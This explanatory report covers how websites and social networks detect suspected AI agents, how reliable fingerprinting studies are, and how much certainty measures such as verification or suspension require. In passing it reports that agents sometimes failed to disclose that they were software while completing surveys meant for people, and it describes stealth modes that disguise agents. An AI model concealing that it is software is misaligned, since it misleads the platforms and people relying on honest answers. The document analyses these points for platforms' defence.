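# How platforms should treat suspected AI agents when they cannot be sure

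## What a suspected AI agent is and how a platform can respond

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions online, such as browsing, posting or buying, with limited human direction. Websites, marketplaces and social networks now have AI agents among their visitors and account holders, and often cannot tell them from people. A suspected agent is a visitor or account that a platform thinks may be an AI agent but has not confirmed. The platform still has to choose a response, which may be to let it through.

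A visitor to an online shop opens a product page, puts the item in the cart and goes to the checkout. The visitor pastes the whole delivery address into the form at once instead of typing it, and clicks buttons without moving the cursor across the screen. Three minutes after the first page loaded, the visitor is one click away from placing an order.

A suspected AI agent could be a customer's AI assistant. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven browsing agents through flight booking, shopping and a forum on a test site that recorded every keystroke and click. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet browser pasted their text, the pointer jumped straight to whatever an agent clicked, and most runs took under three minutes. But the suspected agent could also be a person who uses assistive software. A dictation program can enter a whole phrase at once,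 and someone who navigates by keyboard or voice doesn't need a mouse. Or it could be a fraudster's agent with a stolen card number. The fraudster may be using the same product as the honest customer, in which case studying the software won't tell them apart.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The shop wants to know whether software is acting, whom it acts for, and whether it does harm. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, though platforms often write their rules as if it did.

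Even if the shop proves that a program filled in the form, the program could be the shopper's dictation software. In that case the shopper chose every word and every click, so no agent was at work. If an agent did fill in the form, the shop still knows nothing about the card.

Suppose instead that the shop knows the account belongs to someone who has been a customer for six years. That makes this more likely to be a user's agent, meaning an agent that acts on the instructions of an identifiable person or firm. But a thief could be using the account, since thieves try stolen passwords in bulk and take over old accounts. Even an agent acting for the real customer may do harm, for example by buying up concert tickets to resell.

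An agent can serve a real person and still defeat a platform's purpose. In paid surveys, for example, researchers pay participants for their own answers. In February 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested what would happen if participants delegated a survey to browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity. Agents sometimes refused on ethical grounds. Perplexity's agent completed the survey in seven of 30 attempts, and it always chose the answer that declined to promise not to use AI. The agents were inconsistent about identifying themselves as software. A participant who used one would be a real, identifiable person with a genuine account, but the answers would still be worthless to the researchers.

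People can also do harm without an agent, such as by typing in a stolen card number by hand. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes businesses where underpaid workers solve "prove you are human" puzzles all day so that other people's bots can get past them. Meanwhile, plenty of harmless software, such as monitors that check whether a site is up, acts for someone the shop has never heard of.

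"Harm" can mean different things. Fayolle and colleagues distinguish malicious bots, which commit fraud, send spam or break into accounts, from bots that are merely unwanted because they use bandwidth and crowd out paying visitors. Some disputes fit neither category well. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, for example, Amazon sued over a shopping agent that its own customers had chosen to use.

### From scripts and crawlers to agents

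Automated visitors predate AI agents. Fayolle and colleagues cite industry figures that put bots at between 30% and 50% of web traffic. The simplest bots are programs such as cURL, which fetch the raw text of a page but cannot run the code that makes a modern page work. Many crawlers, which go from page to page collecting material for search engines or for training AI models, work this way. Frameworks such as Selenium and Playwright are more advanced, because they let a programmer script a real browser to click, fill in forms and scroll. A scripted browser looks much more like a person, but the script breaks when the page does something the programmer did not foresee.

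An AI agent replaces the script with a model. In the loop that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent passes the current state of the page to the model as the page's underlying structure, an annotated screenshot or both. The model picks an action, such as clicking a button or entering a name. The agent carries it out in the browser, often through the same frameworks that scripted bots use, and passes the new state back. Nobody has to write code for each page in advance, since an instruction in plain English is enough. The agent can also attempt puzzles that would have stopped a script.

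Where the agent runs changes what a platform sees. Some agents run on the user's own machine, either in a dedicated browser, such as Atlas or Comet, or as an extension, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Their traffic can come from a home internet connection and look like an ordinary browser's. Others run in the cloud. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) likens Muse, Meta's personal agent, to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email and calendar on command. OpenAI's rival product, Dots, similarly gives each agent its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). A shop visited by a cloud agent is dealing with the machine of the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, and many customers may arrive on machines that look alike. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Manus, another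 cloud agent, appeared to be running on a Linux computer in about 97% of its runs, whatever the task.

Agents can hold social accounts too. In the forum task from the same tests, all seven agents found a thread, read it and wrote a long reply. A social network may have months of posts, follows and replies to judge an account by, while the shop has only three minutes of activity. But much automated posting goes through a platform's programming interface rather than a browser, so there may be no mouse or keyboard activity to observe.

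### How many people use personal agents

Until autumn 2026, not many people used AI agents. A survey of 7,675 American adults in June 2026 found that 8% used agentic AI and 40% were willing to hand over at least one everyday task. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, points out that the public relations firm behind the survey sells help with appearing in AI answers, and that it did not disclose how it had defined an agent to respondents. The 8% figure is therefore uncertain, and it is also out of date because it predates Muse and Dots.

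Meta's Muse agent opened on September 8. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A quarter of them, or some 2.5 million people, used it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. OpenAI started Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened Dots to those paying $20 and brought it to Europe, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), which doesn't give a count of users.

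According to measurements by the security company HUMAN, Meta and OpenAI together sent 89% of AI agent requests in October, and Muse alone sent 59% (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). A platform's rule about agents therefore currently applies mostly to these two companies' products, at least where the platform can recognise them.

Agents make few purchases. In the same data, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages. On Black Friday, more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) also puts agents' share of transactions over the long weekend below 1%, and cites shoppers' caution about delegating purchases.

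Manic's numbers are compatible with reports of rapid growth, because if agents place one order in several thousand after such growth, they placed almost none a year earlier. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many agent orders on the fraud-prevention firm's network as in the 2025 peak season. Cheq, a company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic before the holidays, according to *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026). Both firms sell services to shops that worry about agents.

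According to Forter, only 20% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday went through a commerce protocol, a channel designed for software to place orders. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, nevertheless expects the market to "evolve away from agents attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human".

### The basic terms

A user-agent string is a line of text that a browser or program sends with each request to identify itself, such as a certain version of Chrome on Windows. The term predates AI agents and doesn't refer to them. The sender can put anything in the string. Many AI agents also run in a browser built on the same base as Chrome, so their strings look like everyone else's.

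Robots.txt is a file in which a site lists the pages it asks crawlers not to visit. The rules can differ by crawler, and the file does not enforce them. Fayolle and colleagues note that many AI companies' crawlers follow the rules, but that agents browsing on a user's behalf often do not.

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to let people through and keep programs out. Early ones showed distorted letters. Newer ones may show only a checkbox, or nothing, and score the visitor on signals such as cursor movement, cookies and browsing history. Software now solves many of the puzzles, and a check that relies on cursor movement gets little data from a visitor who never uses a mouse.

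A false positive is a case that a platform flags wrongly, and with agents there are two kinds. The platform can mistake a person for an agent, as when the shop flags the shopper with dictation software. It can also correctly identify an agent but wrongly judge it harmful, as when the shop treats a customer's assistant as a fraudster. A better agent detector would not prevent this second error.

A false negative is a case that the platform should have flagged but did not. False negatives also come in both kinds. The platform may mistake an agent for a person, or the shop may recognise a fraudster's agent as software but mistake it for somebody's assistant and let it through.

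The base rate is the share of all visitors or accounts that belong to the class a platform is looking for. For a given detector, the lower the base rate, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a detector catches every agent at the checkout and wrongly flags only one human order in a hundred. At Manic's rate, 100 of every 615,000 orders come from agents. The detector would flag those 100 and about 6,150 orders from people, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong. That share may be very different on product pages, where agents do most of their browsing. The base rate of fraudulent agents is a separate figure.

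### What a platform can do

A platform can respond covertly, by hiding a measure from the visitor or account it affects, or overtly, by telling the affected party about the measure or letting them plainly see it. The table shows where the main responses fall between covert and overt, and what the platform can still repair if it was wrong.

| Response | What the platform does | Does the affected party know? | Can the platform undo it? |
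|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Treats the visitor like any other | There is nothing to know | It can act later, but goods shipped to a fraudster are gone |
| Limit rate | Caps requests, posts or orders over a period | Yes if an error message appears, no if pages merely slow down | Yes, at once; the delay remains |
| Shadowban | Secretly cuts who can see an account's posts | No | For future posts; earlier ones have missed their readers |
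| Degrade messages | Secretly delays, drops, filters or ranks down what an account sends | No | In part; it can release a delayed message, perhaps too late to matter |
| Decoy | Shows false pages, data or a copy of the service | No, unless someone compares it with the real thing | It can stop, but cannot recall false information |
| Label | Marks an account as automated | Yes, as do its readers | Yes, though some readers will remember the label |
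| Verify | Asks for proof that a person is behind the account | Yes | It can restore access, but not the privacy of someone who handed over documents |
| Require identification | Admits an agent only if it proves which operator runs it | Yes | Yes; tasks that failed in the meantime stay failed |
| Block | Refuses access | Usually, though a block can pass for a technical fault | Yes, but the sale may have gone elsewhere |

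The last column makes the covert measures look better than they are. A platform can lift a shadowban in a second, but first it has to learn that the shadowban was a mistake. The affected user doesn't know about the shadowban and so can't report it, whereas a wrongly blocked customer complains the same afternoon.

Several of these responses do little for the shop. A rate limit that would stop a crawler from fetching thousands of pages does not affect a visitor who places one order at a human pace. A shadowban hides a user's posts, so it does nothing to a visitor who only buys something. Decoys are useful against crawlers. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, offers a tool called AI Labyrinth that leads suspected bots into computer-generated pages to waste their time. But if the shop showed a false price to a customer's assistant at checkout, the assistant would pass it on to the customer,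 who would have every reason to believe it.

The responses also test for different things. Human verification tests whether a person is present, so a human fraudster can pass it. Agent identification provides evidence about whom the software acts for. It may well distinguish an assistant from an anonymous script, but a thief who subscribes to the same assistant presents the same operator's credentials. Checking the card with the bank tests for harm directly, and the shop can do it without deciding whether software filled in the form.

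## Estimating whether a visitor or account is an AI agent

A shop may only need to check the payment card, but a survey company, or a forum that wants to label automated accounts, still has to estimate whether a user is an AI agent.

Most methods for detecting agents on websites are forms of fingerprinting, which means recognising software or a device from the traces it leaves in its network connection, browser or behaviour. In 2026 several research groups tried fingerprinting on AI agents, and some reported almost perfect scores. This is good evidence that current agents leave recognisable traces, but few people took part, so it is weak evidence of how often a detector would mistake a person for an agent.

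### What a website can observe

The first piece of evidence is the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. Commercial services label addresses that belong to data centres or have a record of abuse. Fayolle and colleagues used one such service to look up the addresses of the agents they tested, and it listed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as belonging to data centres. For the standard cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern, the figure was 2% or less. Both companies advertise routing through home internet connections, so their traffic seems to come from ordinary households.

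The next step is the TLS handshake, in which the visitor's software and the site agree on how to encrypt the connection. The software opens by sending an unencrypted list of the methods it supports, which varies by program and version. The JA4 tool condenses this opening message into a short code. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 21 codes across their tools and their own browsers. No other tool or browser in the study shared ChatGPT Agent's code, but agents running in ordinary Chrome often had the same code as a person using Chrome.

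The handshake also depends on the computer the agent runs on. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that six agents fell into two groups by the order in which they listed encryption methods. This was probably because some of the machines' processors had built-in support for one of the methods and others didn't, a difference unrelated to the agents' design.

Once the connection is open, the browser requests the page and sends headers, including one that states the user's preferred language. In the same tests, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI never sent the language header. About 89% of Browser Use's requests had combinations of headers that a real browser would not produce.

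A script in the page can then read the browser's attributes, including screen size, installed fonts, number of processor cores and permissions. Two studies, one by Fayolle and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues, independently found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Some agents have a "stealth" mode meant to disguise such details, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes often made an agent easier to spot because the altered details contradicted one another.

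Behavioural evidence takes the longest to collect. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, students left an average of 120 milliseconds between keystrokes and held each key down for 97 milliseconds. They also often pressed a key before releasing the last one. Claude for Chrome, when instructed to type, left less than one millisecond between keystrokes. Manus held each key for 53 milliseconds, which is closer to the human figure, but the time hardly varied between keys.

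The agents also scrolled in jumps, while people scrolled continuously and for more varied lengths of time. Between clicks, people left a curved trail of pointer positions, and the agents left none.

### Agents on the user's own machine

An operator's cloud machines tend to be alike, so a site that has seen a few visits from the operator's cloud agent can recognise many of its other visits.

An agent on the user's own machine has the user's IP address. If it works inside the user's browser, it also has that browser's handshake, fonts and screen size. Fayolle and colleagues note that an extension such as Claude for Chrome can inherit the user's cookies too, so the agent may appear to be a returning, logged-in customer. The site must then rely mostly on behaviour and any small changes the agent makes to the browser.

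In all these experiments, each session was controlled entirely by a person or entirely by an agent. But a real customer may log in by hand, ask an agent to fill the cart, and then take over again to check the address. A detector that averages typing and mouse movement over the whole visit would combine the customer's behaviour with the agent's.

Muse and Dots, the agents that currently have the most traffic, run in the cloud, so they should be among the easier ones to recognise. However, traffic measurements can exaggerate the share that comes from easily recognised agents, because a security company can only count the agents it detects.

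### How well the classifiers performed

Fayolle and colleagues built nine test sites with different defences and one with none. In January and February 2026, they sent 12 tools, six of them AI agents, to the sites and also visited the sites themselves. They collected 1,383 usable visits. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with ten random splits.

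The classifier labeled each visit with the tool behind it or as a person. It was right 59.6% of the time using the IP address alone and 45.4% using the TLS handshake alone. Using both, it was right 80.6% of the time and identified the cloud agents perfectly. Its accuracy was 93.1% with browser attributes alone and 99.3% with all the evidence together.

These figures count mistaking one agent for another as an error, so they don't measure how well the classifier tells people from software. That mistake wouldn't matter to a site that only wanted to know whether a visitor was software. The handshake score is low largely because some local tools resemble one another. The overall score could also hide errors about people, who made only about 3% of the visits. A classifier could have misclassified all of them and still scored about 97%. However, Fayolle and colleagues report near-perfect results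 for each class separately.

Passing a CAPTCHA is weak evidence that a visitor is a person. On the test sites, the researchers passed every defence, but so did some AI agents. Scripted browsers failed when a CAPTCHA showed them a puzzle that their scripts did not cover. Claude for Chrome refused to attempt one of the CAPTCHAs on 20 occasions, citing rules against getting round checks for humans. A CAPTCHA can therefore admit some agents while turning away more scrupulous ones.

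Wang and colleagues put more weight on behaviour. They ran each of seven agents 1,000 times, divided among three tasks, and collected 546 human runs from 56 undergraduates who used their own computers. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of assigned labels that were correct with the share of cases belonging under a label that received it, with 1 being perfect. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser attributes and 0.999 using behaviour, and it made no errors on the test data when it used both.

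The browser score was lower mainly because the classifier confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome with one another, since all three produced the same browser fingerprint on the same Mac. Fayolle and colleagues got more useful information from the browser, perhaps because they collected headers and permission settings that Wang and colleagues' classifier did not use.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested the same seven agents against Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and so probably identified itself. The comparison favours the researchers' classifier, because they had trained it on the same agents. They also didn't test Cloudflare's paid products. Even so, a small site that turns on the free controls can't rely on them to stop agents from browsing.

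Kang and colleagues also reported a perfect score, identifying every agent and every person from behaviour alone. They ran six agents through a sequence of pages 30 times each and recruited 30 people to do the same. Network evidence was much weaker for some products. The classifier never correctly identified Google's agent from its handshake or its headers, which were nearly identical to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents.

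The best evidence takes time to collect. In Wang and colleagues' data, the behavioural score levelled off after about three minutes, by which time most of the agents had finished their task. With browser attributes added, it levelled off after about one minute. Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of just over 0.6 after three page requests. A shop could use an early estimate to decide whether to keep watching, but the visitor may have placed the order before the behavioural evidence is complete.

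### Unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar models

Most of these tests used the same tools on the same pages as the classifier's training data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 in the shop and 0.63 on flight booking. An agent that fills in a long form produces different counts and timings from one that reads a discussion thread.

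With browser attributes included, the score on the unseen task stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents ran on the same few computers throughout, so this result doesn't show how well the classifier would work on a new customer's laptop.

The pages used in Kang and colleagues' test may have made agents easier to tell from people. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in every one of their 30 runs, while people were instructed to complete every page. The classifier's input included the list of pages visited, so it could have identified those four agents by the skipped page, even without any general difference in how agents and people type or click.

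Agents' behaviour also changes. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, and pasting was the most useful single feature in their combined classifier. Kang and colleagues, who used a newer OpenAI model, recorded the agent entering text one character at a time, though the task may explain part of the difference. A site that relied on pasting to recognise this agent would have missed it in the later test.

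Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the AI model behind an agent. They gave 14 models the same browsing software and sent them to Wikipedia to answer questions and to Amazon to shop. A script recorded the order and timing of clicks, scrolls and key presses. The headline F1 score of 96% is for one model on one set of questions. Averaged over the 14 models, the best classifier scored between 73% and 79%, depending on the task set, compared with about 7% for guessing.

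The result depends heavily on the website and on the harness, the software that connects a model to a browser. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained classifiers on six models in one harness and tested them in another, the F1 fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, close to guessing. Training on both harnesses restored it to between 0.74 and 0.81. A classifier trained on Wikipedia visits scored 30% on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon visits scored 26% on Wikipedia.

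Recognizing models that were not in the classifier's training data was harder. The researchers left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could recognize its visits as coming from an unknown model. The score was the chance that a visit from an unknown model looked more unfamiliar than a visit from a known one, so guessing would score 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best result was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite, the model with the headline score of 96%, fell below 0.5 on three of the four task sets because the classifier tended to mistake it for a known model.

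Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that the site already knew the visitor was an agent, and they tested no human traffic, so their classifier can't help the shop decide whether a visitor is an agent. The shop also can't tell from the model's name whom the agent acts for. The researchers treat the technique mainly as a danger to users, because a malicious site that knew the model could choose an attack that works on it.

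### How many people a detector might wrongly flag

A classifier that makes no errors on a test can still have a true error rate well above zero. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of people as agents, the chance that it gets *n* people in a row right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of no errors is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data, or about 109 human runs. With no errors in 109, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.7%. On a site with a million human visits a day, that rate would wrongly flag 27,000 of them as agent visits each day. The true number may be far lower, but the experiment can't establish that.

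| Study | People and computers | Human visits in the test | Highest false-positive rate consistent with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | The authors, on two Linux machines | About 8 in each split | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 56 students, on their own computers | About 109 | 2.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | 30 people, on an author's laptop | 30 | 9.5% |

The calculation also assumes that the visits are independent, but the 109 runs weren't, because each student contributed about ten. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all of a student's runs on the same side of the split. If they divided the runs at random, nearly every student in the test data was also in the training data, usually with the same computer. The 2.7% rate would then apply to new visits from people already in the training data, and the rate for other people could be higher.

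Kang and colleagues' sample is smaller, but each of the 30 people was new to the classifier when tested. The classifier recognised people as human well from the handshake and headers, with F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.95, but they all used the same laptop, so it may have been recognising the laptop instead.

To show that its detector flags fewer than one person in a thousand as an AI agent, a platform would need to test it on about 3,000 different people without a single error. Whether one in a thousand is good enough depends on what the platform does to the people it flags.

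### Evidence about social accounts

A social network can watch an account for months. It can check how old the account is, whom it follows and whether its habits changed suddenly. It can also examine the text of posts and their timing, such as whether the account posts through the night or answers within seconds. Comparing accounts can show whether many of them post the same link within minutes or log in from the same address.

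Each kind of evidence can mislead. Accounts that post at regular times may belong to shops or newspapers that schedule their posts. Coordination between accounts suggests that one organisation runs them, but it may employ people to write the posts. A long history of human use doesn't rule out an agent, because one may have been connected to the account last week.

Text has become less useful for detecting AI agents. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang et al., 2026) reviewed 215 papers published between 2019 and 2024. Older social bots followed scripts, so their posts tended to repeat, but bots that use language models write personal replies that fit the conversation. Their operators can also cheaply produce many versions of a message and test which ones get past a platform's filters, while the platform has to spend money on every check and deal with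 the consequences of every mistake.

Some of the papers in the review report detection accuracy above 98% in controlled tests. Others report that bots enhanced with language models evaded detection in up to 29.6% of cases. These figures come from different experiments, so they can't be compared directly. The bots in a benchmark are accounts that somebody has already identified, so a high score shows that a detector can find similar bots. It doesn't show whether the detector can find bots whose operators have changed methods.

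Even a detector that correctly classified 98% of agents and 98% of people would wrongly flag many people where agents are rare. If 2% of a network's accounts were agents, it would flag as many people as agents.

The papers also predate Muse and Dots. Research on social bots has mostly dealt with accounts that pretend to be people, often to deceive. A detector trained on such accounts learns to find deceptive automation, so it may miss an agent that posts a user's holiday photographs on request, or misclassify it as part of an influence campaign.

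### Which people are likely to be flagged by mistake

None of the fingerprinting experiments reports its errors by disability, language or type of internet connection, but the signals the classifiers use suggest who is at risk of being misclassified.

People who use assistive software are the clearest example of humans who may be mistaken for agents. The most useful feature in Wang and colleagues' combined classifier was pasting, followed by how much the mouse's path curved, how long the visitor held each key and how long they waited between keys. Someone who dictates and navigates by voice may produce no measurements for the last three. The classifier records a missing measurement as −1, so they may get the same value as an agent whose pointer jumped straight to the button.

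The same problem could affect the much larger group of visitors whose browsers or password managers fill in names, addresses and card numbers, as well as the many people who paste a password or discount code. Other features, such as scrolling, might still mark these visitors as human. Undergraduates on their own computers are too narrow a group to show whether these visitors would be affected.

People who use a VPN, which sends their traffic through another company's server, risk being flagged because of their IP address. The server is often in a data centre, so a service that labels addresses would describe their connection much as it would a cloud agent's. Similarly, Fayolle and colleagues ran their simple scraping programs on local machines, but a quarter of the addresses recorded for the programs had data-centre and abuse labels, mainly because Cloudflare's servers stood between them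 and the test sites. People who use privacy tools to disguise their browser's details also risk being flagged, because these tools can create the kind of contradiction that gave away the agents' stealth modes.

Very active posters risk being mistaken for AI agents because of the timing of their activity. When Kang and colleagues classified visitors using only the timing of requests, the F1 score for people, who were browsing normally, was 0.54, the lowest of the ten classes of visitor they tested. Someone who moderates a busy forum or replies to hundreds of customers a day would have a rhythm even closer to a program's.

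Writing in a second language should have little effect on the fingerprinting classifiers, which don't analyze a visitor's text, but it matters more when a social network judges text. A detector that treats plain, predictable wording as a sign of AI may flag people who write carefully in a language they are still learning. Many of them also use translation or AI editing, so a model may have chosen some of the words even though the person decided what to say. Xiong and colleagues identify detection across languages as a serious gap in the research.

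A good average accuracy can hide all of these errors, because each group may be a small part of the traffic. The rule of three applies to each group separately, so to show that a detector flags fewer than 1% of people who dictate, a platform would have to test it on about 300 of them and find that it flags none.

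## Setting how much certainty each measure requires

If a platform wrongly suspects that a seller is an AI agent, a suspension may cost the seller a month's income, while an identity check may take five minutes. The suspension therefore needs much stronger evidence. How much stronger depends on how likely the account is to do harm, how much of that harm each measure would prevent, and how badly each would hurt someone innocent.

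### From a flag to a probability of harm

Suppose a social network has 1,000,000 accounts. People run 980,000 of them, and undeclared AI agents run the other 20,000 (2%). A quarter of the agents, or 5,000, do harm. The network's detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people as agents.

The detector flags 28,800 accounts, of which 19,000 (about 66%) are agents and 9,800 are people. If harmful agents are as easy to detect as harmless ones, 4,750 of the flagged accounts, or only 16.5%, are harmful agents. Some of the flagged people may do harm too, but looking automated is no evidence of that, so the example treats all the flagged people as innocent.

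Of the other 24,050 flagged accounts, 9,800 belong to people whom the detector mistook for agents and 14,250 belong to harmless agents. A better detector would reduce only the first number. Even if it never flagged a person, only 25% of flagged accounts would be harmful, because 25% of all agents are harmful. To be surer that an account is harmful, the network needs evidence of what the account does, such as complaints from other users or links to known scams.

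The base rate matters just as much. If agents ran only 0.2% of accounts, the same detector would flag 1,900 agents and 9,980 people. Only 16% of the flagged accounts would be agents, and 4% would be harmful agents. For agents to make up 66% of flagged accounts again, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one person in a thousand.

Computer security has struggled with this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson argued that an intrusion detection system needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea how low the false alarm rate needed to be.

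The base rate of agents on a real network is unknown. The nearest public figure may be Meta's (2026) estimate that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. But people can run fake accounts by hand, and an agent can work for a genuine account holder, so the share of agents could be quite different.

Counting flagged accounts doesn't establish how common bots are. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) examined research that relied on Botometer, a tool that scores how much a social media account resembles a bot. One version of the score assumes that about half of all accounts are bots, and another assumes 15%. Researchers who expect many bots set a low score threshold for flagging accounts, and so find many bots. To choose the right threshold, they need to know what share of accounts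 are bots, which is what they are trying to measure.

The illustrative network would have the same problem. Suppose it sees 28,800 flags and knows that the detector catches 95% of agents, but isn't sure how often it flags people. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of people, then 2% of accounts are agents. If it wrongly flags 2%, fewer than 1% of accounts are agents. At 2.88%, people alone would produce all 28,800 flags, and the network might have no agents. The largest of the fingerprinting experiments on people could not rule out a rate of 2.7%. To learn its base rate, a network has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of accounts, whether flagged or not.

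### The threshold for a single measure

Let *p* be the probability that an account does harm. Let *B* be the loss that a measure prevents if the account is harmful, and *C* the loss that it causes if the account is innocent. On average, acting prevents a loss of *pB* and causes a loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

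If a measure does as much damage to an innocent account as it prevents from a harmful one, the threshold for acting is 50%. If wrongly suspending an account does four times as much damage as a correct suspension prevents, the threshold rises to 80%. If a measure does only a twentieth as much damage to an innocent account as it prevents from a harmful one, the platform should act when the probability that the account is harmful is above about 5%.

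The same formula appears in several fields. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it instead of a fixed cut-off, such as 50%, to decide which security alerts deserve an analyst's attention. Doctors use an equivalent version to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) writes it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of the treatment and *H* is its harm. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat a patient who has more than a 10% chance of being ill. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with chemotherapy. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it isn't very probable, but chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor wants to be almost certain of the cancer first.

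For most measures, *p* has to be the probability of harm. A network that suspended accounts because they were 66% likely to be agents would be using the wrong number, since the flagged accounts are only 16.5% likely to be harmful. But sometimes automation is itself the problem, as in a paid survey. Similarly, the accuracy of a label that marks an account as automated depends only on whether software runs the account. In those cases the platform can set *p* to the probability that the account is an agent, and *C* becomes the loss to a person it wrongly treats as an agent.

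### Choosing between doing nothing, verifying and suspending

Platforms usually have more than two options. Suppose the illustrative network can leave a flagged account alone, suspend it, or ask it to verify that a person is behind it. In arbitrary units, leaving a harmful agent alone causes a loss of 10, and suspending an innocent account causes a loss of 40. Verification causes a loss of 1 when the account is innocent. When the account is harmful, a loss of 4 remains, because some people who run harmful agents will pass the check themselves.

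The average loss from each response depends on how likely the account is to be harmful.

| Response | Loss if harmful | Loss if innocent | Average loss at 4% | Average loss at 16.5% | Average loss at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.65 | 9.50 |
| Verify | 4 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 3.85 |
| Suspend | 0 | 40 | 38.40 | 33.40 | 2.00 |

Verification is better than doing nothing when 4*p* + (1 − *p*) is less than 10*p*, which means *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. Suspension is better than verification when 40(1 − *p*) is less than 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 39/43, or about 91%. Since the probability of harm is 16.5%, the network should verify. If agents ran only 0.2% of accounts, with the same detector and the same flags, the probability of harm would be 4% and the network should do nothing.

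The network should suspend accounts above 80% certainty if it can't verify them, but above 91% if it can, because suspension must then do better than verification, which already stops more than half of the harm. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains a similar extension that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer made in medicine, where a single treatment threshold splits in two when a further test is available. The doctor rules out the disease below the lower threshold, treats it above the upper one, and orders the test in between.

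To suspend a flagged account, the network would need evidence about 50 times as common among the harmful accounts as among the innocent ones. Suppose half of the harmful accounts, but only 1% of the innocent ones, had posted a link to a known scam. Then about 2,375 harmful and 240 innocent accounts would have both the flag and the link, and 90.8% would be harmful, which is just enough to justify suspension.

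Human review would be a fourth option. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) analyzes this choice for content moderation, where a platform can leave a comment up, remove it, or pay a fixed cost to have a person decide. At 16.5%, human review would be better than verification on the illustrative network if it cost less than about 1.5 units per account and the reviewers were always right. Yadav assumes only that the platform treats the reviewers' decisions as final, not that those decisions are always right.

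### How easily the answer changes

Verification is only slightly better than doing nothing, with a total loss of 43,050 across all 28,800 flagged accounts, compared with 47,500. Doing nothing would be better if verifying an innocent account caused a loss of 1.2 units instead of 1, perhaps because more people gave up and left, or if the detector wrongly flagged 1.5% of people. It would also be better if harmful agents were better at hiding. If the detector caught 60% of them and 95% of the harmless ones, only 11% of flagged accounts would be harmful. The decision against suspension is much more secure, since suspension would produce a total loss of 962,000.

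A detector's score can also be a poor estimate of the actual probability. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments that several people had already rated as toxic or not. When the model gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, only 49% of the raters, on average, had called it toxic. A network that treated such a score as the probability of harm would suspend an account that it should only verify. Adjusting the scores to fit the human ratings roughly halved the average discrepancy on ordinary traffic but did not remove it. Yadav did not test agent detectors, but a platform would have to check one in the same way before applying any threshold to its scores.

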